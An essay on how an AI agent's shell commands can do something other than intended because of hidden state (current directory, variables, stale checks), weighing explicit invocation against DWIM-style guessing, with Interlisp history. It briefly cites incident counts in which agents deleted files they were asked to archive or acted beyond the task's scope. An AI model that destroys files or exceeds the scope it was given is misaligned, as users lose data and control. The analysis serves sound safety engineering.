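# When an agent's command means something different from what the agent intended

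## What a command's meaning depends on

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing commands to a computer and reading the output. Programmers designed most of these commands long ago for people typing at a keyboard, and kept them short by letting the user leave out details such as which folder, copy, or settings to use. The computer fills in the missing details based on its state when the command runs. The same command can therefore do different things at different times, and an agent can issue one that runs without an error but does something the agent did not intend.

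Designers can address this in two broad ways, either with software that guesses what the user meant or with commands that state everything they depend on.

### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer describes some tools to it and wraps it in another program, the harness. The model emits a structured request, known as a tool call, which the harness carries out, returning the output as text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the damage agents have done to people's files, finds that harnesses typically offer built-in tools for common jobs, such as reading or editing a file, and a shell tool for everything else. The Open Group's POSIX standard for Unix-like systems defines a shell as a program that "interprets sequences of text input as commands". *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues,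 2026) distinguishes the shell from the terminal, which is only the channel that text passes through, and from the command-line tools, such as `rm` or `git`, that the shell starts.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers developers a shell tool. The tool's documentation, *Bash tool*, gives an example in which a user asks for a list of the Python files in the current directory. The model replies with structured text containing the command `ls *.py`. The model never runs commands itself, so the developer's program runs this one in a shell and sends the output, including any error messages, back to the model. The model then either requests another command or answers the user.

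*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness appends each output to the prompt, and the model produces its next step from that longer prompt. An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times before it answers. During the loop, it learns about the machine only from text that reaches the prompt, so if no output has included the name of the current directory, the agent has to infer where it is.

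### One command, two directories

Suppose a user keeps two project folders, `/home/ana/site` and `/home/ana/release`, and each contains a folder called `build`. The one in `site` holds scratch files a compiler can recreate in a minute, while the one in `release` holds the only copy of a finished product. The user asks an agent to delete the scratch files, and the agent runs `rm -rf build`.

Here `rm` means remove, `r` extends the removal to everything inside a folder, and `f` turns off requests for confirmation. Because `build` does not begin with a slash, it is a relative pathname, which the system looks up from the current directory. The command therefore deletes the scratch files if the shell is in `site`, but the product if it is in `release`.

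The output and exit status are the same in both cases. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *rm(1p)* entry lists standard output, the channel for a command's ordinary results, as "Not used", and a successful removal returns an exit status of zero, the number that signals success. Two other cases look the same. With `-f`, `rm` prints no error and leaves its exit status unchanged if the folder does not exist. If `build` is a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another location, `rm` removes the link but not the files at that location.

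| What `build` is, where the command runs | What disappears | Output | Exit status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch files | The scratch files | None | 0 |
| The only copy of a product | The product | None | 0 |
| Nothing of that name | Nothing | None | 0 |
| A link to a folder elsewhere | The link; the files stay | None | 0 |

A person who reviews only the command's text before it runs is no better able to tell what it will do. The filters that many harnesses use to block dangerous commands have the same limitation. Zhong and colleagues point out that these filters match patterns in the text, while the same program can have different effects depending on its arguments and environment.

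Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, has a formal definition for a close relative of this problem. Let *h* and *h′* be two histories of what happened on the machine, Γ(*h*) what the interface shows the agent after *h*, and *A*(*h*) the set of next steps that are safe and within the task's rules after *h*. The interface is operationally ambiguous when

Γ(*h*) = Γ(*h′*) and *A*(*h*) ∩ *A*(*h′*) = ∅,

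that is, when the agent sees the same thing in both cases and no single next step is right in both. Wang's own example is a request that a server carries out but whose reply gets lost on the way back. Sending it again may duplicate the effect; not sending it again may, for all the agent can tell, leave the job undone. A stronger model can make a better guess about which case it is in, but it cannot guarantee the right step in both.

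The `rm` example doesn't strictly meet this definition, because in either case the agent can safely run `pwd`, which prints the current directory. But `rm` also prints nothing when it works as intended, so the agent has no particular reason to check, and by then it is too late to save the product.

### Five kinds of hidden state

The current directory in this example is hidden state, which is a fact that changes what a command does but that the command does not mention and whoever issues it is not considering. There are roughly five kinds of hidden state.

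- Place, meaning the current directory. `rm -rf build` deletes a different folder in every directory that has one.
- Names, meaning variables, aliases and the search path. `rm -rf "$OUT"` deletes whatever the variable `OUT` stands for at that moment. An alias can make a familiar command word run something else, and the search path, a list of folders, settles which of several programs called `python` starts.
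- Configuration, meaning the settings of the user, the project or the machine. `rm -i` asks before it deletes, and a language setting determines which replies count as a yes.
- The condition of the objects themselves. `mv draft final` renames `draft` to `final` if nothing called `final` exists. If `final` is already a folder, the command puts `draft` inside it.
- History, meaning what earlier commands left behind. `cp -r src backup` makes a copy called `backup`. Run again, it puts another copy inside the one it made before, at `backup/src`.

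The `mv` and `cp` examples depend on a rule in *Target directory*, a page of GNU's manual for the file commands on most Linux systems. When the last name in the command belongs to a folder or a link to a folder, `mv` and `cp` normally put the file inside that folder. The manual warns that even a successful `mv` doesn't show whether the file was renamed or moved into a folder, because another program may have created the destination folder in the meantime.

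These categories overlap, so they are more useful as a list of places to look than as a theory. For example, the repeated `cp` could just as well go under the condition of objects, and a language setting is usually stored in a variable.

Because the last clause of the definition concerns what is in view, whether state is hidden depends on who issues the command. Bolin explains that Codex puts the current directory into the model's prompt at the start of a session and adds a message if the directory changes. The directory is therefore much less likely to be hidden from that agent, but it can become hidden again. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items meant to represent it, and that list may omit facts the agent could read earlier.

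Harnesses also differ in what they carry over from one command to the next. The shell tool in Anthropic's developer documentation keeps a single shell process alive, so directory changes and variables persist. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts a separate process for every command. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, a directory change in Claude Code's main session persists as long as the new directory is inside the project or another folder the user has added. Otherwise, the harness returns to the project directory and adds a note to the output. Exported variables do not persist, but aliases from the user's startup file apply to every command. Users can also change a setting so that directory changes don't persist.

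An agent might run `cd build` and then, in a separate tool call, `rm -rf *`, which deletes nearly everything in the current directory. Claude Code usually carries the directory change over to the second call, so the deletion empties `build`. If this behaviour is turned off in the configuration, the second call starts in the project directory, and the same command empties the project unless a permission prompt stops it.

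These errors can also accumulate. Bin and colleagues observe that when a workspace persists between commands, an agent can build on its earlier work, but a mistaken intermediate state can also spread into later steps.

### Three failures that look alike

The mishaps people tend to describe as "the agent ran the wrong command" can have at least three different causes, which need different remedies.

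The agent may have had the wrong goal. Zhong and colleagues cite a report in which a user asked an agent to archive files and the agent deleted them. The command did what the agent intended. A more precise command language would not have helped, because the agent would still have used it to delete the files.

An agent can also have the right goal but write an invalid command. For example, it might misspell a program's name, and the shell returns "command not found". The agent loses a step, but the error message goes into the prompt, so it can try something else.

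An agent can also have the right goal but write a valid command that means something else. For example, one agent ran `rm -rf build` in `release` when it thought it was in `site`. The command succeeded and printed no message. Everything that follows is about commands like this.

Others have made these distinctions before. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Norman (1981) defined a slip as performing an action one did not intend, and excluded errors in choosing goals. He included mode errors, in which someone misjudges the situation and does what would have been right in the situation they thought they were in, which fairly describes the agent in `release`. For agents, *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking actions before they run, sorts each trial by outcome into a success, a "clean failure" that the system refuses and the agent can recover from, or a "silent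 failure" that takes effect on the wrong target without any signal. Invalid commands normally cause clean failures, while valid but unintended ones normally cause silent failures.

The best available count suggests that valid commands with unintended effects cause a minority of the trouble with agents. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, and found that the model had taken a wrong action in 130 of them. They attributed 76 of these to a wrong goal, 50 to a wrong scope (the agent understood the task but did more than the user asked) and 27 to incorrect use of a tool, with some reports counted in more than one category. Valid but unintended commands would mostly fall among the 27, and not all of those involve hidden state, since some came from misplaced quotation marks visible in the command. Better commands would therefore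 not prevent most of the reported harm. The figures are a poor guide to frequency, however, because people report disasters but rarely file a public report when an agent moves a folder to the wrong place and somebody moves it back.

### The two answers

The guessing approach is called "do what I mean", or DWIM, after a design tradition in which software infers the intended command and runs it instead of the literal one. In the example, a guessing shell might infer from the agent's last hour of work on `site` that it meant the `build` folder there, and delete that folder. The agent can keep writing short, incomplete commands, and the tool has to work out the rest.

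The other answer is explicit invocation, in which a command names everything its meaning depends on, so that it refers to the same objects and operation in any context. The agent would write `rm -rf /home/ana/site/build`, and its current directory would no longer matter. When writing the command, the agent has to work out the details that the context would otherwise supply.

Many existing tools allow some of this but don't require it. The shell tool in Codex has a field for the working directory, and the model fills it in in Bolin's sample call, but the tool requires only the command. If the model leaves the directory out, the tool has to supply a default. GNU `mv` has a `-T` option that turns off the special treatment of folders, so if `mv -T draft final` succeeds, it must have renamed `draft` to `final`.

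Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) reports that the company's coding agent made mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved out of the project's root directory. The developers changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, which begin with a slash and name every folder on the way, and found that the model then used it "flawlessly". The result is encouraging, but it is one team's account of one tool, without numbers, and it concerns place, which is probably the easiest of the five kinds to write into a command.

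Five kinds of evidence bear on the two answers. Formal argument, like Wang's, can establish what no agent could guarantee through a given interface, however capable the model, but not how often the bad case arises. The record of past designs (Interlisp, the Unix shell, Git, several programming languages) covers decades of real use, but without controls, and nearly all the users were people. Studies of people who misread a device's state were controlled, but their results may not carry over to language models. Reports from deployed agents show that a failure happens, and often how, but they don't give a rate. Controlled tests of agents are the most direct evidence. Wang's, for instance, change only the interface and keep the task, starting state, injected fault and model the same, so a difference in the outcome can be attributed to the interface. It is less clear whether the difference would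 be as large in ordinary work, where nobody injects the faults.

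## What explicit commands can and cannot guarantee

Explicit invocation is appealing because a command that states everything it depends on should do the same thing in any context. No command that changes anything can meet that standard if we apply it strictly. Some notation helps show why, and what designers can have instead.

### A command's effect as a function

Let *s* be the state of the machine, meaning the value of every variable that could matter: the current directory, the settings, the contents of each file. A command *c* turns *s* into a new state *E*(*c*, *s*), where *E* is the effect function. Let Δ(*c*, *s*) be the list of changes, that is, each variable whose value is different afterwards, with its new value. The command is independent of a variable *v* if

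Δ(*c*, *s*) = Δ(*c*, *t*) for all states *s* and *t* that differ only in *v*.

The folder that `rm -rf build` targets depends on the current directory. Writing the full path, as in `rm -rf /home/ana/site/build`, removes that dependence, but the effect still depends on which program `rm` runs, whether the account may delete things there, and what the folder contains.

A command that changes the world must depend on some state, if only the state of the thing it changes. If a command were independent of every variable, it would make the same changes from any starting state, so running it a second time would make the same changes as the first. But after the first run every variable already has its new value, so the second run has nothing to change, and the list of changes Δ must be empty for both runs. Designers can still choose which variables to pin by requiring the command to state them.

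Names have a similar limit. In *Naming and Binding of Objects*, Saltzer (1978) defined a context as a mapping from names to objects, and held that a name has meaning only relative to a context. The context for an absolute pathname is the root, the top folder of the file system, so `/home/ana/site/build` can be a different folder on another machine. It is still more dependable than `build`, because the root changes far less often than the current directory.

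Saltzer also described unstable bindings, where a name's meaning changes after someone writes it down but before a program uses it. If a colleague renames `site` and creates a new folder with the old name, the agent's absolute path is still valid but leads to the wrong files. To always refer to the same object, a system needs unique identifiers, which it assigns when it creates objects and never reassigns.

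### Naming the object does not fix the effect

Naming a target exactly guarantees that the command acts on the right thing, but not that the target is still in the state the agent expects. Suppose an agent correctly names `/home/ana/site/build` as the folder to delete, but a colleague has saved the only copy of a report there since the agent last looked. The command deletes the intended folder and the report with it.

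A command that changes a number can identify its object completely without determining the result. The result of "Add 2 to the stock count of item 88" depends on the present count and on how often the command runs. "Set the count to 12" produces the same count from any starting point, however often it runs. However, if the count was 10 when the agent read it and a colleague has since sold three, setting it to 12 erases the sale. "Set the count to 12 if it is now 10" avoids this, because the tool rejects the command when the count is 7. The condition "if it is now 10" is an expected-state argument, the part of a command that states what the agent expects to be true when the command runs.

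An explicit command can still rest on a false belief. An agent that wrongly believes the scratch files are in `release` can give the full path `/home/ana/release/build` in a delete command, and the command will remove the product regardless of the current directory. But the full path puts the mistake in the text of the command, where a reviewer or a filter might catch it.

### Why better reasoning is sometimes not enough

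When an interface is operationally ambiguous, no agent can guarantee a safe next step. An agent chooses based on what it has seen, including everything earlier in its prompt. If it has seen the same things after two histories, *h* and *h′*, it makes the same choice after both or, if it chooses at random, makes each choice with the same probability. Let *a* be the probability that its step is safe after *h*, and *b* the probability that its step is safe after *h′*. No step is safe after both histories, so *a* + *b* ≤ 1, and after at least one of them the agent's step is safe with probability at most 1/2.

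A model that has learned that 90% of such situations are of type *h* can treat them all as *h* and be right 90% of the time. To do better, it needs information that the interface doesn't supply.

Wang identifies two remedies, both of which change the interface. It can reveal the state, so that the agent sees different things in the two cases:

Γ′(*h*) ≠ Γ′(*h′*).

Or it can leave the agent in the dark and make at least one next step safe either way:

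*A′*(*h*) ∩ *A′*(*h′*) ≠ ∅.

Here Γ′ and *A′* are what the agent sees, and its safe next steps, under the changed interface.

### A payment with a lost reply

Suppose the agent in Wang's example of the lost reply had asked a payment service to charge a customer $40 for order 1017. Retrying might charge the customer twice, and stopping might leave the order unpaid.

The service can reveal the state by letting the agent look up the charges for the order. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper around an agent's tools that does such a lookup before any retry. The lookup returns true, false or unknown, and the wrapper repeats the request only on false. "Unknown" is necessary because many services keep several copies of their data, and a copy that hasn't caught up shows no charge where there is one. The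 lookup also has to catch errors such as a charge for the wrong amount, so a developer has to write out everything that should be true after each task. A small risk of a double charge remains, for instance if the first request is slow and arrives just after the lookup has found nothing.

The other remedy is to make "send it again" safe whether or not the first charge went through. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a stock count to 12 is idempotent, but charging a card is not. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft web standard, describes a fix that many payment companies already use. The client generates a unique key for each operation and sends it with every attempt, and a server that has already handled the key doesn't perform the operation again. Some servers may not do this, so the client has to know in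 advance whether a server does.

According to *Advanced error handling*, in the payment company Stripe's documentation, Stripe keeps each key for at least 24 hours and may then delete it, after which a retry with the same key can charge the customer again. Whether a retry is safe therefore depends on how long ago the key was first used, which is another piece of state missing from the command. If a charge is still unresolved after a day, Stripe advises looking up what happened instead of retrying. Even a safe retry can leave the agent uncertain whether the charge went through, because if the first attempt ended in an internal server error, retrying with the same key returns the same stored error.

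The agent also has to keep the key. If the harness removes the key when it shortens a long conversation, the agent will probably make up a new one, and the service will treat the retry as a new charge. Stripe recommends storing keys where they survive a restart. For agents, that suggests the harness should manage the keys instead of the model.

Expected-state arguments also make repetition safe. The 2014 web standard that Fielding edited with Julian Reschke, since replaced by a newer version, lets a server tag each version of an object. A client can send the tag with a change, and the server must not make the change if the object's current tag is different. Suppose order 1017 has the tag `v7` when the agent reads it, and a successful charge changes the tag to `v8`. If the agent requests a charge on condition that the tag is still `v7`, the customer pays at most once, however often the agent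 sends the request. This requires the service to make the charge and change the tag in a single step.

The agent also learns from a refusal that something has changed the order, but it can't tell whether the change came from its own earlier request or someone else's. The standard therefore lets the server reply with a success code if it has verified that the requested change is already in place. Git, the version-control program, has an option to overwrite a shared branch only if the branch is in the expected state.

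### Whose permission a command uses

A command can name its object in full and still go wrong because of the permissions it runs with. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a file called `(SYSX)STAT`. The staff gave the compiler permission to write anywhere in the directory `SYSX` so that it could write this file. Users could also name a file for debugging output, and one user named `(SYSX)BILL`, which held the company's billing information. That user didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing information with the debugging output.

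The user had clearly named the file, but the compiler acted with two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which set to use for which file. Hardy called a program in this position a confused deputy.

The obvious repairs all fail. If the compiler had refused to write to other directories, it would have blocked users with good reasons to put their output there. The programmers could not have made it refuse `SYSX`, because that name didn't exist when they wrote the code, and some users might have had legitimate access to files there. Protecting `(SYSX)BILL` alone would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two permissions, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

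Hardy's solution was to replace names with capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies an object and grants permission to use it, and a program can't make one up. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics. Hardy reports that systems built this way were usually smaller than comparable conventional ones, though he worked for a company that made such a system. He also concedes that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

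An AI agent is often in the compiler's position, because its commands may run with all of the user's permissions while the names in them can come from a web page or file that somebody else wrote. In a capability design, the harness would give the agent a handle for `site/build` and none for anything in `release`, so an attempt to delete the product would fail with an error. That protection disappears when the task requires both folders, because an agent with two handles can still pick the wrong one.

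### Facts that go stale between check and use

A cautious agent can check before it acts, for example by listing a folder's contents before deleting it. But another program, person or agent may change the folder between the check and the deletion. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Agents are more exposed than ordinary programs to data changing between a check and the action that relies on it, because the model has to read one result and write the next command in between. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks that used tools for banking, messaging, travel and office work. They judged by hand that in 56 of them a later step relied on something that an earlier step had read and that could have changed since. In the messaging tasks, the gap between the two steps averaged 1.70 seconds, and it fell to 0.07 seconds when they fused the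 steps into one tool with no model in between. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only lowered the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.

The 56 tasks show where a collision could happen, but Lilienthal and Hong did not measure how often one does. If changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, the chance of at least one during a gap of *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), or about λ*t* when the gap is short. A gap 24 times shorter therefore makes an accidental collision about 24 times less likely. This calculation does not apply to an attacker who can choose the moment. To close the gap entirely, the tool has to test the condition and act on it in one indivisible step.

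Research on this problem in agents is still limited. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on it. One is Lilienthal and Hong's. The other found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change after an agent plans an action but before the agent takes it.

Waiting for human approval can make the gap between an agent's last check and its command much longer. If a user approves a deletion twenty minutes after the agent proposed it, the command runs at least twenty minutes after the agent last checked the folder.

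### When to guess, ask or refuse

Since no command can pin everything, tools and agents will sometimes have to fill in a detail themselves. They can guess, ask someone who knows, or refuse to go on. Let *p* be the chance that the best guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of asking. If the answer to a question is always right, guessing makes sense only when

*p* × *L* < *c*.

Refusing loses the value of the unfinished work, and it is the best choice when that loss is smaller than the loss from either guessing or asking. This is a simple case of the value-of-information problem, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

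Here are two commands with invented numbers, where a question takes two minutes of the user's time, priced at $2.

| | Move a folder | Permanently delete a folder |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the guess is wrong | 5% | 0.1% |
| Loss if it is wrong | $5 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss from guessing | $0.25 | $20 |
| Cost of asking | $2 | $2 |
| Cheaper choice | Guess | Ask |

The agent should ask about the deletion, even though its guess there is fifty times less likely to be wrong than its guess about the move. It should guess only if the chance of error is below *c*/*L*, which is 40% for the move and 0.01% for the deletion, so no single confidence threshold suits both. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of existing methods, some of which ignore the stakes. Its own method weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it requires from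 the user, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking.

If the deletion would only free up disk space worth $1, the agent should leave the folder alone instead of guessing or asking. It could also move the folder to a trash directory, which would reduce the $20,000 loss to something like the $5 one and make guessing reasonable again. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes a related distinction between final actions and ones the user can still correct, and its model of an assistant weighs a question differently in each case.

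The agent can often find the answer itself by running `pwd` or reading a file. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) proves that, in its model of a single blocked task, the best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches. That number rises with the penalty for submitting a question. In one set of examples, the agent asks at once when the penalty is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60.

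A low error rate per command can still mean a high one per task. If each command has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in 300 commands is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

To keep that figure below 1%, the agent would need an error rate of about 1 in 30,000 per command. The rule doesn't change, because the expected losses and the burden of asking both add up over the 300 commands. But 99.9% reliability is much less reassuring if a single error can ruin the whole task.

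### Weak points of the rule

The rule requires a value for *p*, which nobody knows very well. In the deletion example, the decision depends on whether *p* is above or below 0.01%. After *n* similar commands without an error, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, so it would take about 30,000 deletions without an error to justify guessing.

Worse, hidden state gives an agent no reason to doubt its command. If the agent doesn't know there are two folders called `build`, it will put *p* near zero, and under the rule it will go ahead without asking. An expected-state argument avoids this problem because the tool compares the expected state with the actual one every time, even when the agent has no doubts. Agents have also tended not to ask when they should have known that something was missing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which agents tended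 to invent missing arguments, and in which ten models all asked too few questions, a bias that worsened as conversations grew longer.

The 26% figure also assumes that errors are independent, but an agent that is wrong about its current directory will probably get several commands in a row wrong. In an extreme case, the 300 commands fall into ten sessions of 30, and each session has a 0.1% chance of going wrong from start to finish. The chance of any error drops to about 1%, but a failed session produces 30 bad commands, so the expected number is still 0.3. Correlation also makes checking less effective, because approval from a second copy of the same model adds little if that copy has the same mistaken beliefs about the machine's state.

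Asking gets more expensive, and less useful, the more an agent does it. At two minutes each, 300 questions would take ten hours. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites older research on people which found that the cost of an interruption depends on when it comes. People who face a stream of questions may also stop reading them. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember their users' preferences, allows for this kind of failure by modelling an answer that has a fixed cost and may be wrong, though it offers no evidence on how accurate real answers are. If *ε* is the chance of a wrong answer and the agent simply follows what it hears, asking costs *c* + *ε* × *L*, so the agent should guess when

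(*p* − *ε*) × *L* < *c*.

If a user approves everything, *ε* equals *p* and the left side is zero. Asking then interrupts the user without any benefit, even before an irreversible command. The agent would have to look for a better source, make the command reversible, or refuse.

The cost of asking also depends on who has to answer. When a tool rejects a person's incomplete command, the person has to stop and retype it, which is a good reason for tools to guess. When it rejects an agent's command, the agent usually needs only one more pass through its loop. If that pass costs $0.02 instead of $2, the tool in the folder-moving example should guess only when the chance of error is below 0.4%, down from 40%. This favours tools that require complete commands, as long as the agent looks up the missing detail instead of inventing it.

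## Programs that guess what the user meant

In the early 1960s, a trivial typing error could delay a programmer by a day, because programmers handed in their work on punched cards and collected the output hours later or the next morning. In *History of Interlisp* (2008), Teitelman recalls his dismay in 1960 at an error message about a misspelling of DIMENSION on line 70. If the computer could identify the word he had meant, he saw no reason for it to stop.

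Warren Teitelman later wrote DWIM, the program that gave "do what I mean" its name. He was working on BBN Lisp, a version of the programming language Lisp, at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One night the keys of his teletype kept sticking and doubling letters, which caused one error after another. He realized that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing, even without knowing what the program was for. He wrote DWIM to try to make the computer do the same. BBN Lisp grew into Interlisp, which researchers at Xerox were still developing in the 1980s. Teitelman dates DWIM to 1970, while Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* dates it to 1968.

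### How DWIM made a correction

The Lisp interpreter, the program that carries out Lisp commands, called DWIM when it met a function with no definition or a variable with no value. According to *DWIM*, a chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, the interpreter called it for no other errors. DWIM then compared the unknown word with a list that mixed common built-in names with names the user had recently defined or used. It scored each pair of words by

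closeness = 1 − *d*/*n*,

where *d* is the number of disagreements between the two words and *n* is the length of the longer one. A correction normally needed a score of at least 70%. `CONX` differs from `CONS` in one letter out of four, which gives 75%, so DWIM could correct it. A doubled letter did not count as a disagreement. If two names were equally close, DWIM made no correction, so it left `CONZ` alone, which is one letter away from both `CONS` and `COND`.

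When a single name was the closest match, DWIM substituted it and printed a message, and the computation continued as if there had been no error. If the mistake was in a program the user wrote, DWIM usually repaired the program too.

In the manual's main example, a user defines a factorial function called `FACT` and makes several typing errors in the definition. The user then tries to display it with `PRETTYPRINT`, a command that prints a program with neat indentation, but types `PRETTYPRNT((FACCT]`. There is no function called `PRETTYPRNT`, so the interpreter calls DWIM. DWIM scores the match with `PRETTYPRINT` at 91%, because one letter of eleven is missing, then prints `=PRETTYPRINT` and runs that command.

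The misspelled `FACCT` is a harder case. When `PRETTYPRINT` receives a name that has no definition, it normally prints a note that the name is "NOT PRINTABLE" and stops. The interpreter doesn't treat this as an error, so it doesn't call DWIM. The developers therefore made `PRETTYPRINT` itself call the spelling corrector whenever it receives such a name. The corrector finds `FACT`, and the user sees the definition they wanted.

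Finally, the user runs `FACT(3)`. The interpreter encounters five errors in the definition, DWIM corrects them one by one, and the call returns the correct answer, 6.

### When it asked first

DWIM had two settings, TRUSTING and CAUTIOUS, and Interlisp came with CAUTIOUS switched on. The names suggest a bigger difference than there was.

| Mistake | TRUSTING | CAUTIOUS |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelling in a command the user has just typed | Corrects it and reports | Corrects it and reports |
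| A misspelling in a program the user has written | Corrects it and reports | Asks |
| A 9 or 0 in place of a parenthesis, in such a program | Asks | Asks |

The parentheses share keys with 9 and 0 on many keyboards, so a user who misses the shift key types a digit. Under either setting, DWIM also requested confirmation before splitting two run-together words. It did the same before rerunning part of a program to make a correction, unless every function involved was on a list of functions safe to repeat.

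If the user didn't answer within a set time, the program normally made the correction anyway. Teitelman describes people starting a computation, going for coffee, and coming back to find it finished, with several corrections made while they were away.

DWIM corrected misspelled commands without asking, even in CAUTIOUS mode. An older edition of the manual comes closest to giving a reason. In it, Interlisp's *Automatic Error Correction* links approval to corrections that would change the definition of one of the user's functions. A wrong correction to a program stays in the program and affects every later run, while a typed command runs once. But how long a correction lasts is a poor guide to how much damage it can do, because a command that deletes something does its damage in a single run.

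The developers adjusted the rules as people complained. In a note dated October 1978 in the source text of Interlisp's manual, Teitelman wrote that DWIM would now ask before changing capital letters to lowercase, or the reverse, in a user's program. Until then, it had made these changes without asking or reporting them.

### Commands that work are out of reach

DWIM could act only when the literal command failed. An agent that runs `rm -rf build` in the wrong directory gets no error, so a corrector like DWIM would never start. A command's developers can extend correction to more cases, as they did with `PRETTYPRINT`, but they still need some visible sign of trouble, such as a name with no definition.

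A more ambitious program could examine valid commands and replace those that look wrong, but nearly all valid commands are what the user intended. Suppose 1 valid command in 1,000 is unintended, and the program flags 90% of those and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 valid commands, it would flag 90 that were unintended and 999 that were fine. Replacing them all would break 999 commands to repair at most 90. A program that replaces only commands that produce an error message avoids this problem, because those commands cannot run as they stand and the program only has to work out what should replace them.

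The manual's defence of DWIM rests on the same fact. According to the manual, even a wrong correction did "no harm", because the user would have had to step in after the error anyway. They could stop the computation, reverse the change with Interlisp's UNDO command, and make the right correction by hand. The one exception was a wrong correction that started something destructive and lost information before the user could interrupt it, which the manual says had not yet happened.

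### The story of "delete *$"

The *DWIM* entry in FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, reprints a story from the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. In the story, Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, a research centre in Palo Alto. The text editor there named backup files by adding `$` to the end of the original name. To clear out old backups, a programmer typed `delete *$`, meaning every file whose name ends in `$`.

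There were no backup files, so the interpreter reported that it could not find `*$`, assumed that the programmer meant `delete *`, and started to delete every file on the disk. The programmer stopped it after it had deleted about half a dozen.

This anecdote has no date and no named victim, and it comes from a glossary that collects jokes as well as definitions. It also doesn't quite fit the manual. By the manual's formula, `*$` and `*` agree only 50%, which is below the usual threshold for a correction. If the story is true, the command interpreter must have used a looser rule.

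Still, it is a good test of the idea, because the programmer had made no mistake. The disk already had no backup files, which was what the programmer wanted, so the right response was to do nothing. If there had been even one backup file, the interpreter would have deleted it and stopped. The command's effect therefore depended on hidden state, namely whether the disk held any backups. The guess replaced what would have been a harmless error message with a valid command that nobody intended.

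The interpreter reported its assumption, but by then it was already acting on that assumption. UNDO might not have helped. Interlisp could reverse an operation because it had recorded the information needed to reverse it, but a deleted file can't be restored this way if the file system keeps no copy.

### What people mistyped

The developers of DWIM thought that it "almost never" made a wrong correction. This claim in the older manual is based on experience with "perhaps fifty different users", and the manual gives no figures. *Spelling Correction in User Interfaces* (Durham, Lamb and Saxe, 1982) reports figures for a spelling corrector added to RdMail, an email system that several hundred researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used. The figures cover 41 days of use.

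RdMail's commands consisted of keywords such as `headers` and `delete`, which users could abbreviate. When a keyword wasn't in the program's table, the corrector looked for entries the user could have mistyped by swapping two letters, getting one letter wrong, adding one or leaving one out. During the study, users had to confirm every correction.

In 21,361 sessions, RdMail handled 455,811 keywords and failed to identify 2,527 of them, about 0.55%. The corrector and its users resolved 27% of these errors. Users accepted a spelling correction for 16% of the errors, and for another 11% they chose among the commands an ambiguous abbreviation could stand for. For 13% of all the errors, the corrector offered exactly one correction and the user accepted it.

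Most of the remaining errors were not misspellings. Control characters, stray digits and punctuation marks made up about a quarter of all 2,527 errors. Another fifth seemed to be mistakes of vocabulary or grammar, where the user had forgotten the right word or used one that belonged somewhere else. One user, for example, typed the operating system's command for logging off while still inside the mail program. A spelling corrector is little use there, because the user spelled the word correctly.

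When the corrector offered spelling corrections, users accepted one only 66% of the time. Some refusals were probably accidental, and some users were playing with the program (one seems to have typed 28 misspellings of `put` in a row). Even so, a version that ran its best guess without asking would probably have been wrong fairly often.

Durham and colleagues concluded that almost any interactive program should have a corrector, mainly because theirs was simple to write and used only about half a second of computer time a day. The benefit was also modest, at 682 errors resolved, or one for every 31 sessions. The log covered only keywords that the program failed to identify, so the study could not count cases where a user typed a valid keyword that did something they hadn't intended.

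They also worried more about wrong corrections than the Interlisp developers did. In an example they admit is contrived, a user who wants to print a file called `WITE` on a printer called Dover should type `dover wite`, but leaves out the first letter and the space and types `overwite`. The corrector changes this to `overwrite`, and the program permanently removes the user's deleted messages.

Asking for confirmation does not reliably prevent wrong corrections if the default answer is yes, because users habitually press the return key whenever a program offers a default. Durham and colleagues therefore made "no" the default. After the study, RdMail went back to correcting its main commands without asking, since users could reverse their effects or had to confirm them separately. It still asked before correcting the name of another program to run, since the wrong program might delete files.

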